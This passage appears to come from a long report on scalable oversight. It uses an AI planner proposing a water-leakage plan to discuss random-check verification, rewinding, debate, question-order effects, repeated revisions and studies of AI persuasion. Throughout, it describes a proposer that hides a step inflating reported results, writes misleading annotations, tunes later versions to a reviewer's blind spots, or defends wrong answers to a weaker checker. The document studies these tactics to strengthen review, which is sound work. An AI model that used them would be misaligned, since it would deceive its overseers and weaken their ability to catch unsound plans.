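| Checks carried out correctly | Random draws: passes needed | Random draws: sound plan approved | All twenty once: unsound plan approved | All twenty once: sound plan approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
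| 100% | 59 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 99% | 60 | at least 55% | at most 1% | at least 82% |
| 90% | 66 | at least 0.1% | at most 10% | at least 12% |

At 99% reliability, checking the whole list takes a third of the work of drawing requirements at random and gives better guarantees on both sides. At 90% reliability, checking the whole list misses the 5% target. Random drawing does badly because it repeats some requirements and misses others, so a 95% chance of checking a particular requirement takes about three draws for every requirement on the list. Zhang and colleagues found the same difficulty with a schedule that had 100 requirements, which would need 332 passes at 90% reliability. They note that checking every requirement once would be enough if nobody made mistakes.

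The rule that one failed check ends the review could also be relaxed, since a utility is unlikely to reject a year's plan because someone misread a pressure log. A colleague could repeat every failed check, and the plan would be rejected only if both people found a failure. If each is 99% reliable and their mistakes are unrelated, then after checking all twenty requirements they would approve a sound plan at least 99.8% of the time and an unsound one at most 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues analyse a different rule. These figures also wouldn't hold if the two people's mistakes were related, and a confusing record could easily mislead both.

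No number of rounds of questioning can make up for a requirement that nobody wrote down, and the list of items that every forecast must cover has the same limit.

### When small checks beat one large one

Since every extra round carries a risk, it might seem best to check the whole plan in one go. The trouble is that people make more mistakes when they have to keep more material in mind. Zhang and colleagues express this in a simple model:

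c = f × e^(−ℓ/r)

Here ℓ is the mental load of a check, meaning how much the reviewer has to read and remember. The term f grows with the reviewer's expertise and the effort they can spend on the check, while r grows with expertise alone. Splitting a review into smaller checks lowers ℓ for each one, but it also leaves less effort for each and requires all of them to go right. Splitting helps only if ℓ falls enough to make up for both drawbacks.

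Their worked example is the multiplication of two large tables of numbers. In the utility's budget, one table might list the materials each street needs and the other what each supplier charges for them. Multiplying the tables gives the cost of every street with every supplier. To check the result without redoing it, the reviewer picks a random set of suppliers and adds up their prices for each material. The reviewer then uses these combined prices to calculate a total for each street, and compares it with the sum of those suppliers' costs for that street in the proposer's table. If any figure in that table is wrong, at least half of the possible sets of suppliers will produce a mismatch. A false table therefore has at most a 50% chance of passing one check and at most about a 3% chance of passing five.

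Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one complete multiplication, giving each method the same total effort and the same calculator. The targets are at most a 5% chance of accepting a false result and at least a 90% chance of accepting a true one.

| Method | False result accepted | True result accepted | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete multiplication | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% | No |
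| Five random checks | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% | Yes |

Doing the complete multiplication correctly would catch every error, but in the model the reviewer has a 6.2% chance of getting it wrong. Five is also the only number of random checks that works, because with four the reviewer would accept too many false results, and with six they would reject too many true ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumed loads. If the complete multiplication had half the mental load, a reviewer using it would accept a false result at most 3.4% of the time and a true one at least 96.6% of the time. It would then meet both targets and do better than the small checks on true results. Zhang and colleagues chose these loads for illustration and did not measure them. Their analysis also leaves open whether conversation adds anything, since a reviewer could run the same five checks on a finished table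 without asking the proposer any questions.

For the leakage plan, this suggests looking for checks that cover much of the plan with little mental effort. Reading twelve steps and judging them all at once is a single check, but it takes a lot of effort. Comparing one requirement with one record is easier but covers only a twentieth of the list. The random totals work so well because each is easy to compute and has an even chance of catching an error anywhere in the table, but few claims about pipes and pressure have the mathematical structure that makes this possible.

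### Claims that survive a few wrong entries

Random checks are far more useful when a result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers it relies on were changed. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls such a result *robust* and proves that a weak checker can verify it by questioning a single AI system and testing only a few of those answers, without a second, truthful system to argue the other side. If the result depends on every answer being correct, no efficient method can exist in general, because the checker would have to test them all.

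Suppose the utility has 40,000 connections, and the proposer lists which ones would keep enough pressure after step 5. According to the list, 95% would, and the head of operations would object only if the true share were below 90%. If the plan is bad enough to object to, more than 5% of the entries must be wrong. A reviewer who correctly checks 59 random entries would then find at least one wrong entry more than 95% of the time. Checking 59 entries would also be enough for four million connections.

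But the dialysis clinic is one entry in 40,000, so an error there barely changes the overall share. To confirm by random checks that no connection loses pressure, the utility would need about 120,000 checks to pass, three times the number of connections. The head of operations should therefore use random checks for claims about totals and shares, and check the clinics, schools and hospitals one by one.

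Unlike Zhang and colleagues, whose reviewer can make mistakes, Chen, Kalai and Xi treat human answers as correct by definition. They acknowledge that people err, though, and suggest making results robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. This helps with careless mistakes but does little against those that everyone at the utility would make, such as mistaking step 9 for routine bookkeeping.

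In a long conversation, if the supporting argument is too large to hand over, the proposer can invent each part when asked, fitting it to the questions it has already heard. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. The checker saves the AI system's state just after the system has worked out its full argument, asks about one detail, then restores the saved state before asking about another. The system answers each question without having heard the others, so it cannot fit its answers to them.

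Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that made up to 67 million calls to an image classifier. A median of about 76 calls was enough to verify a result, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. For the smaller computations, repeating the work was faster. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere the checker does not restore. A utility that runs the planner on its own servers could prevent this, but one that rents it through a website would have to trust the supplier to do so.

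### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also studied what happens when one language model questions another, using runs from *Trust but Verify*. In these runs, one model answered a question and broke its argument into smaller claims, and a second model accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged the weakest part of the argument. They counted how often the second model accepted the original answer unchanged. The runs used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still.

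| Questions | Answering model | Checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
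| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was a good sign that an answer was right. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A head of operations who asks sharp questions about a plan's budget but none about its hydraulics could fail in the same way.

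In a further test, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these defences. When Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Most attempts to mislead Haiku failed, but they used only two strategies, and the theorem has to cover every possible strategy.

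No humans took part in these simulations. The checking models didn't draw requirements at random or keep an evidence value, and they could accept an answer without challenging it. The results show how conversations between particular models turn out. They don't confirm the theorems or measure how reliably a tired engineer compares two records. To test human reviewers, Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which people would review the same claims in one large check, in small checks with all the evidence supplied, or in small checks with evidence on request.

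### When the AI system asks the questions

A planner that doesn't know what the utility cares about may also need to ask the reviewer questions. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, designed *Dialogic Reinforcement Learning* around this idea. In August 2020, Kosoy presented it at AI Safety Discussion Days, a series of online meetings, as "my draft proposal for an end-to-end solution of the AI alignment problem".

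The goal is for the AI system to do nearly as well in the long run as the best possible course of action, judged by the user's values and knowledge. The system has to learn both from the user, so it asks questions in a precise formal language. The language can describe how the world responds to actions, what the user values, and *corruption*, meaning anything that manipulates the user or makes their answers unreliable. It can also describe the questioning itself, so the system can reason about how its questions affect the user.

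A formal question might be about the probability of a statement or the expected size of a quantity. Few users could read such a question, so the system adds an annotation in ordinary language and has to convince the user that it matches the question. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, and answers the question if they can. Over time, the system and the user build a shared vocabulary, defining harder concepts in terms of those they have already agreed on.

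For the utility, most of the danger comes from the annotation. The planner's formal question might be whether a lower reported leakage figure is worth a given sum, while the annotation reads "How much would you pay to cut leakage?" The head of operations would answer the annotated question sincerely, and the planner would learn to value step 9. Kosoy proposes that the system also write a refutation, a text arguing that its own annotation is wrong. This borrows from debate, and it helps only if the system can find the flaw and the user can recognise it.

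Kosoy also warned that questions can be an "attack vector", because a question can change the person who answers it. An experiment with witness interviews shows this can happen with present-day systems. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot that asked misleading questions produced nearly three times as many false memories as the control condition, and about 1.7 times as many as a survey with misleading questions. The chatbot's immediate feedback may have strengthened the effect by confirming what people said.

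Kosoy would protect users by quantilizing the questions, so that the system draws at random from the better ordinary ones. This assumes that finding a useful question takes much less searching than finding a harmful one. As the system learns what corrupts its user, it can steer further away from harmful questions. But misleading questions like those a careless interviewer asks are not rare, so a system that learned from ordinary interviews might draw them often.

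The user can also ask questions. The system translates each question into the formal language and argues both for and against its translation. The user then decides whether to accept the translation before getting an answer. Kosoy saw a particular danger in detailed descriptions of possible futures. If the head of operations asks what residents will think a year after step 5, the planner might answer with realistic letters, speeches and news reports. Those texts could sway the head of operations just as real ones would, and if the predicted future contained a manipulative message, the head of operations would be exposed to it now. Kosoy suggested keeping answers short or designing the system to recognise the danger, leave out the harmful part and tell the user about the omission.

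### Answers that depend on the order of questions

A system that learns from people's answers also has to deal with the fact, known to opinion researchers for decades, that those answers can depend on what came before. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* describes a survey of about 1,000 people in which half the respondents heard two questions in one order and half in the other. The answers differed by more than chance could explain for all four pairs of questions. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when the interviewer had just asked about President George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% otherwise.

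Someone who chooses a whole sequence of questions can use it to influence the answers. In the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, a civil servant shows how leading questions can produce a majority for or against national service. The polling company Ipsos tested the two sets of questions on 2,158 British adults in 2024, giving each set to half of them. According to Ipsos' *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*, support for national service differed between the two groups. Ipsos used both the wording and the preceding questions from the programme, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

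Later questions may also unsettle an answer that someone has already given. People who answer the same question twice in a row should give the same answer, but a different question in between can make the second answer uncertain. *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) tested this prediction with 325 people and twelve sets of issues, and the results supported it, contrary to earlier claims. If the planner asks whether night-time pressure matters, then asks about the cost of leaks, then asks about pressure again, the head of operations may give two different answers about pressure without having learned anything.

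The order and wording of questions can affect answers even when they look neutral. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), a paper on websites that match voters with parties, warns that people give early questions more weight and answer later ones less carefully, which a dishonest designer could easily exploit. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an attempt to steer people's stated preferences by wording alone. The experimenters asked which path "reflects better decision-making" to draw attention to the quality of decisions, and which "has better immediate outcomes" to draw attention to short-term results. A planner could similarly ask which plan shows better engineering or which gives better figures by March, and step 9 would do well only on the second question.

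Kosoy expected users to be *fickle*, meaning that they change their answers, and thought that the answers to many pairs of ordinary questions would depend on the order in which they were asked. The proposal gives later answers priority over earlier ones, and when two answers conflict, the system explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. Kosoy argued that if a user's beliefs have no single consistent interpretation, learning any reasonable one should be good enough. That is plausible when the inconsistency is harmless noise, but if the planner controls the order of the questions, it also controls which interpretation it learns. Giving priority to later answers then rewards the planner for repeating a question after asking others that make the user likely to change the answer.

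The utility can reduce this risk by not letting the planner choose the order of the questions. Its staff could shuffle them, ask two people the important ones in opposite orders, and treat a question as unsettled if their answers differ. British polling companies have to publish all the relevant questions from a poll in the order they asked them, and the utility could keep the same kind of record of every question that came before an approval.

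### Binding answers only before irreversible steps

Since people change their minds, the system also needs a rule for when an answer is binding. Kosoy's rule is to ask for a binding answer only when the system must commit to an irreversible action, or shortly before. The system then describes the best available trade-offs under each possible answer. This gives the user as long as possible to think and shows what they would lose by delaying. If the user changes a binding answer later, the system should recover as well as it can.

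In the leakage plan, lowering the pressure can be reversed within hours, so the planner could act on a provisional answer to step 5 as long as someone was watching the clinic. Sealing off an old main is much harder to undo and would need a binding answer on the day of the work, even if the head of operations had agreed to it in March. In a later version of the theory, Kosoy found that a separate rule was unnecessary, because the system would use the user's own beliefs about whether their judgement will improve to decide between waiting and acting. That version assumes that the user can tell a real improvement in their judgement from being worn down.

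Kosoy also described a variant with an emergency stop. The system starts by assigning a small probability to the possibility that all its assumptions are wrong and it should shut down at once. If it later assigns a high enough probability to its user ever confirming this while not being manipulated, it shuts down without waiting to be told. Kosoy noted that this doesn't help if the user would realise the problem only after a disaster.

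Most of Kosoy's proposal is still an unproven design, unlike the theorems of Zhang and colleagues. It assumes that most questions are fairly safe, that people's beliefs do not change too fast, and that the system starts with a safe way of behaving, such as doing nothing or imitating a human. Kosoy defined precisely what it would mean for the system to be no more dangerous than leaving it switched off, and gave reasons to think this achievable, but did not prove that the design achieves it. Kosoy also pointed out that the system can become confident of how its user will answer one kind of question by asking enough of them, but can never be certain that no counterargument would change the answer. If the design needs refutations to keep annotations honest, a worst-case guarantee may therefore not be achievable.

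## Allowing revisions and long contact: what repetition does to judgement

The head of operations will seldom leave a plan as submitted. When a check shows that step 9 raises the estimate of household use, they send the plan back, and the proposer can return a new version within minutes. But the limit that random checks place on false approvals applies only to one fixed plan. Zhang and colleagues point out that a revised answer starts a new review, and that their theorems do not control the error across repeated revisions and reviews.

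### Each resubmission is a new chance

Suppose an unsound plan has a 5% chance of approval each time the proposer submits a version, and that the tries are independent. If every version is unsound, the chance that at least one of n versions gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This comes to 40% for ten submissions and 64% for twenty. The figure rises because each resubmission lets the proposer try again after a failure. Asking twenty more questions about a fixed plan would not have this effect, because the same plan would have to pass every one.

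The statisticians Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study the same problem in AI systems that write an answer, score it with an automatic evaluator and revise it until the score is high enough. They compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher repeats an analysis until a chance result looks significant. Suppose that in each round t a wrong answer has a chance of at least cₜ of passing, whatever happened in earlier rounds. They prove that the chance of a wrong answer passing by round T is then at least

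1 − e^(−(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T))

If the chance stays at 1% per round, the sum in the exponent grows without limit. A reviewer who makes only one mistake in a hundred rounds, but keeps reviewing new versions indefinitely, is certain to approve a bad plan eventually unless a sound one arrives first.

Cho and Sun distinguish tasks that a system could solve with more attempts, where a wrong early version may lead to a right one, from tasks beyond its ability, where every approval is a false approval. If the utility asks for leakage to be halved by March without digging up any roads, there may be no honest way to do it, and each further revision is another chance for a step like step 9 to be approved. The head of operations should tell the proposer at the start that "no plan meets these conditions" is an acceptable answer.

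### Dividing one error allowance

A utility that wants to allow revisions can decide what total chance of false approval it will accept, then divide it among the submissions. With a total of 5% and ten submissions, each review may have at most a 0.5% chance of approving an unsound plan. The total then stays at or below 5% even if the reviews are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the first review can use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time so that the sum never exceeds 5%.

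Allowing revisions requires a stricter review. In the earlier case of twenty requirements, random draws and a reviewer who carries out 99% of checks correctly, reducing the limit on a flawed plan's chance of passing from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of checks needed from 60 to 105. It also lowers a sound plan's guaranteed chance of passing from about 55% to 35%. But a sound plan can be resubmitted after a mistaken rejection, and over ten submissions its guaranteed chance of passing at least once is about 99%, if the proposer always supplies the right records.

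Checking all twenty requirements once is again less work. At 99% reliability, it limits the chance of false approval to 1% per submission, so a total allowance of 5% covers five submissions.

The head of operations can divide an allowance only if they know the error rate of one review, so a review can't end simply when they feel convinced. Cho and Sun offer a partial solution for automatic evaluators whose error rate is unknown. They collect wrong answers that received high scores and compare each new score with those scores. If few of the wrong answers scored as high, the new score counts as evidence for release. This evidence adds up over the rounds towards a threshold, much as in Zhang and colleagues' method. On a set of programming tasks, this rule released fewer wrong programs too early than rules that waited for high confidence or a stable score. It still released programs for many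 of the tasks that the system eventually solved.

The utility could build a similar collection from old plans that impressed its staff and then failed. But the guarantee covers only tasks beyond the system's ability, so the rule may still release a wrong attempt on other tasks. The guarantee also holds only if new failures do not tend to score higher than the old ones, and a proposer that adapts to its reviewer could violate this condition.

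### What a rejection tells the proposer

Real submissions are not independent. A head of operations who has caught the change in household use once will look for it again. If the chance of false approval starts at 5% and halves after each rejection, the chance of at least one false approval in ten submissions is about 10%. But the proposer also learns from rejections. If the chance starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each rejection, the chance of at least one false approval in ten submissions is 63%, almost as high as for twenty independent submissions at 5% each.

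The video streaming system in *ReForge* (2026) shows how this learning can happen. A language model rewrites the program that chooses the picture quality, and each new version must pass an acceptance test before anyone uses it. The model receives the test scores of earlier versions, so it can tune later ones to the test. Because the test uses 16 recorded episodes from a new network, it cannot distinguish a program that works on the whole network from one that works only on those recordings.

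Even ten yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities about what the reviewer will accept, and written reasons reveal much more. The proposer learns from the first rejection of the leakage plan that the head of operations checks household estimates. It might learn from the second that they read the tables but not the appendix. After several rounds, even a sincere proposer that corrects every fault it hears about will submit a plan whose remaining faults are mostly ones that this reviewer overlooks.

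Refusing to give reasons would slow this down, but it would also prevent repairs, since the proposer cannot protect the dialysis clinic if nobody mentions it. The head of operations could instead explain each objection fully but hold back a few checks and run them only on the final version. The proposer should not be told what these checks are or how earlier versions would have scored on them. After a held-back check causes a rejection, the proposer can adjust to it, so the utility needs a new one. The utility has to rerun the other checks on every version, because a change to step 5 can break a promise in step 8 that was sound the week before.

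### How often revision repairs a plan

The case for allowing revisions is that they often fix unsound plans. Suppose that each revision has a fixed chance of turning an unsound plan into a sound one, and that the head of operations approves every sound plan and 5% of unsound ones. The table shows what happens to a plan that starts out unsound.

| Chance that a revision repairs the plan | False approval within 3 submissions | Sound plan approved within 3 | False approval within 10 | Sound plan approved within 10 |
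|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 10% | 13% | 18% | 27% | 50% |
| 50% | 9% | 70% | 10% | 90% |

If half of all revisions succeed, allowing ten submissions instead of three raises the chance of a sound plan by 20 percentage points and the chance of a false approval by only one. If one revision in ten succeeds, the extra submissions still help more often than they harm, but they double the risk of false approval. The utility therefore needs a rough idea of how often revisions succeed and whether later ones succeed as often as the first.

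Two experiments with language models suggest that they don't always do so. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) examined an AI system for mental health support in which a second model audits each reply and can ask for changes. The first revision brought most of the improvement and typically corrected clear faults, such as asking too many questions. Later rounds mainly made the wording more generic, which would be a poor result for a leakage plan, where "improving data quality" is already too vague a name for step 9.

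*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared revision with and without a judging step. When a model kept revising without a judge, its answers grew longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. When a judge compared each revision with the previous version and kept the better one, quality rose consistently, and the process stopped when revisions no longer improved the answer. The head of operations can do the same by comparing each new plan with the previous one and asking for every change to be marked. But this method keeps whichever version the judge prefers, so if the head of operations finds vague wording reassuring, it will favour plans with vague wording.

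### An experiment with revised plans

Asking for a revision may also affect how carefully people read the result. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested this with 30 people recruited online. The task was a standard planning puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Each participant worked with four planners and saw two problems from each. One planner, a conventional search program, was always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and the experimenters arranged for half of their plans to be correct.

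The first of these language-model planners gave only a plan. The second added an explanation. With the third, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line onwards. The new version was not guaranteed to be correct. Participants accepted or rejected each plan and earned a bonus for correct verdicts.

| Planner | Share of plans that were correct | Average number of correct verdicts out of 2 |
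|---|---|---|
| Search program | 100% | 1.76 |
| Language model | 50% | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanation | 50% | 1.76 |
| Language model with revision | 50% | 1.38 |

People who could have the plan rewritten judged slightly worse than people who could not. They also trusted the planner slightly more, rating it 4.45 out of 7 at the end, compared with 3.85 among people who could not request revisions. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed a planner would correct itself when given the chance, and so read the second version less critically. Participants had little reason to assume this, because the same model wrote both versions.

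The timing of the questions further weakens the comparison. For the plain language model, participants gave their verdict on the original plan, then learned whether the plan was right, and then rated their trust again. With revision, they gave both the verdict and the second rating after seeing the rewritten plan. The 0.6-point gap in trust is therefore partly between people who had just seen a rewritten plan and people who had just learned, half the time, that the plan was wrong. Trust in the revising planner rose only from 4.12 to 4.45. The experiment also allowed only one revision per plan, so it cannot show the effect of repeated revisions.

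Explanations did improve verdicts significantly, but the experimenters had prepared them by hand, and they correctly stated whether the plan worked and where it failed, for instance that the robot had not moved a certain ball. Participants read the explanations before giving their verdicts. The result shows that people can use accurate information about a plan's faults. It doesn't show how they would respond to a misleading explanation from a planner that was optimizing for approval or was mistaken.

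### Whether longer conversations persuade more

Most evidence on how contact with an AI system changes people's minds comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a policy with a language model for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Conversation was more persuasive than a single written message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. This comparison does not show how much further exchanges would add in a much longer conversation.

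Studies that follow persuasion turn by turn mostly find that it rises and then levels off. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) measured people's acceptance after each of five turns. In its control condition, acceptance rose early, but after the third turn it did not change significantly from one turn to the next. The pattern may depend on the model. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) ran six-turn debates and found that weaker models stopped gaining sooner while stronger ones kept improving, though another model assigned the scores. In a pilot test, *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had one language model try to influence another over 8, 16, 32 or 64 turns, and the influence kept rising until it levelled off near 64. A human reviewer may respond differently from a model, so these two results are mainly a reason not to assume that the effect always stops growing after five turns.

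*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found at most a weak link between the length of a conversation and its effect. In one experiment, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive. Participants could end a conversation early, so those with the strongest doubts may have talked longer.

The amount of material in a conversation seems to matter more than the number of turns. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. In the first two studies, AI systems moved these ratings by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did, while elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by about 8. After being coached with the AI system that had beaten them, the debaters moved ratings by just under 10 points.

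The AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the experimenters made them write at the debaters' length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, while the number of turns hardly changed (6.4 compared with 6.5). Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

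This is a reason for the head of operations to limit the length of each answer as well as the number of rounds. If a proposer answers one question about night-time pressure with 37 claims, the head of operations can't check them all. A short answer with one claim and the record behind it would be easier to test, although a strict limit could also exclude a relevant warning.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

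A utility may use the same AI system every day for months, and the system could steer its staff a little at a time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment on this kind of prolonged contact. They built their own chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

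One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert argument had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth of that of the open conversation.

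Part of the explanation is that the covert arguments seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the experimenters added economic news and conversation topics to create openings. Rarity does not explain everything, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions changed no more. The weekly surveys also showed no build-up of the effect over time.

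Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. The covert conversations contained a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open ones. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as the control group did.

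Long contact alone therefore need not produce strong influence, at least at this dose. Other results suggest that slower or subtler effects are possible. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI system lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not raise it. In a review, a similar loss of confidence could lead a head of operations who was sure that step 5 endangered the clinic to stop pressing the point without coming to believe that the step was safe. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying such changes, with more than 30,000 conversational turns from 770 Italian adults in four waves of persuasive conversations. It describes earlier findings on repetition as mixed.

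### From opinions to approvals

The protection that voters had in the field experiment, where the subject had to come up in conversations about other things, largely disappears in a plan review. Every round is about the leakage plan, so a review is much closer to the single open conversation than to eight weeks of passing remarks. Knowing that the proposer wants approval may not help much, since people in the open conversation were persuaded even though they could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

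Persuasion also fades, but a reviewer usually decides before it does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the effect on people who answered a later survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A head of operations who approves the plan at the end of the last conversation decides when the effect is strongest. For a step that can wait, such as sealing off an old main, they could end the discussion, set the papers aside for a few weeks, and then decide from the written record.

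Choices that people make after receiving advice are closer to a reviewer's decision than opinions are. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had about 2,000 people choose a book under one of five conditions. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored title. In one condition 22% did, which is consistent with chance, but in one of the chatbot conditions 61% did. Little is at stake in choosing a book, and most people have no strong reason to prefer one title over another.

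The head of operations has more to lose and knows the network. Knowledge helps somewhat. AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew a good deal about the issue, and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. In the experiments on consistently wrong advisers, people who began with more confidence were also harder to persuade. Both findings suggest that reviewers should write down their own view of each step before reading the proposer's case for it.

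In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI system to persuade, so the results do not show how much an honest proposer would unintentionally sway a reviewer. The utility can also check many of a plan's claims against records and measurements, which is rarely possible for a view on basic income.

### Learning a system's faults

Long contact could also protect reviewers by teaching them where the system goes wrong. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. In the third experiment, with 420 people, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered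 correctly with the most confidence, so following the adviser meant giving up a correct answer. Half the participants saw the correct answer after each discussion. The results below are for participants who held full conversations.

| | Gave up a correct answer after four true arguments | Gave up a correct answer after four false arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not see them | 38% | 48% |

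People learned to resist the bad adviser when they got feedback. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times about as often as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a difference that could easily be chance). They had noticed some of the faults, since they accepted false arguments less often than true ones during the first four discussions, but this did not make them more cautious later.

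Feedback did not give full protection either. In an earlier experiment, 61% of participants followed the adviser on the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, even after seeing that it had been wrong four times. They realised that it was often wrong but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. A head of operations who discovers several bad forecasts will face the same uncertainty, and should not assume that they were just mistakes.

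People were more willing to abandon a correct belief when the adviser argued for a false one after giving four honest answers, each confirmed (the 67% in the table). A proposer whose forecasts for steps 1 to 8 have all come true would be in a strong position to get step 9 approved. In the fourth experiment, a good record helped an AI adviser much more than a human one. People followed an AI adviser 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

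The utility can supply feedback, but more slowly than an experimenter can. Lower leakage may take months to show, and a mild winter can reduce leakage as much as a good repair. Small trials shorten the wait. If the proposer forecasts the effect of lower pressure on one street, engineers can measure it within days and tell the head of operations before the next version arrives. They must measure the water that escapes; otherwise step 9 would count as another success in the proposer's record. The record should also be based on steps similar to the one under review. Ten correct forecasts about where to place listening devices are weak evidence that the proposer knows which buildings draw water at night.

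## Adding a critic or a second reviewer

A second adviser may know which buildings draw water at night, and could tell the head of operations about the dialysis clinic, or point out that step 9 repairs nothing, months before any results come in. Researchers have measured how much such an adviser helps by comparing two kinds of experiment. In *consultancy*, one adviser talks with a judge and argues for an answer that may be wrong, while in *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which should work as long as refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

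Ordinary plan review is close to consultancy. The head of operations can ask anything, but every answer comes from the system that wrote the plan, and nobody else can point out what it omitted. Unlike a consultant, a real proposer isn't told to defend a bad plan. But if its training rewarded approval, it may have learned to defend whatever it submits, and consultancy shows how bad the result could be.

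### One adviser or two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave judges two-answer questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The advisers, most of them from a university debating team, had the full story and could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges could stop at any time, with a small penalty for each extra round.

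In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human advisers with language models. Each model drafted 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Without an adviser, human judges were right 60% of the time and AI judges 48%.

| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
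|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 54% | 76% |

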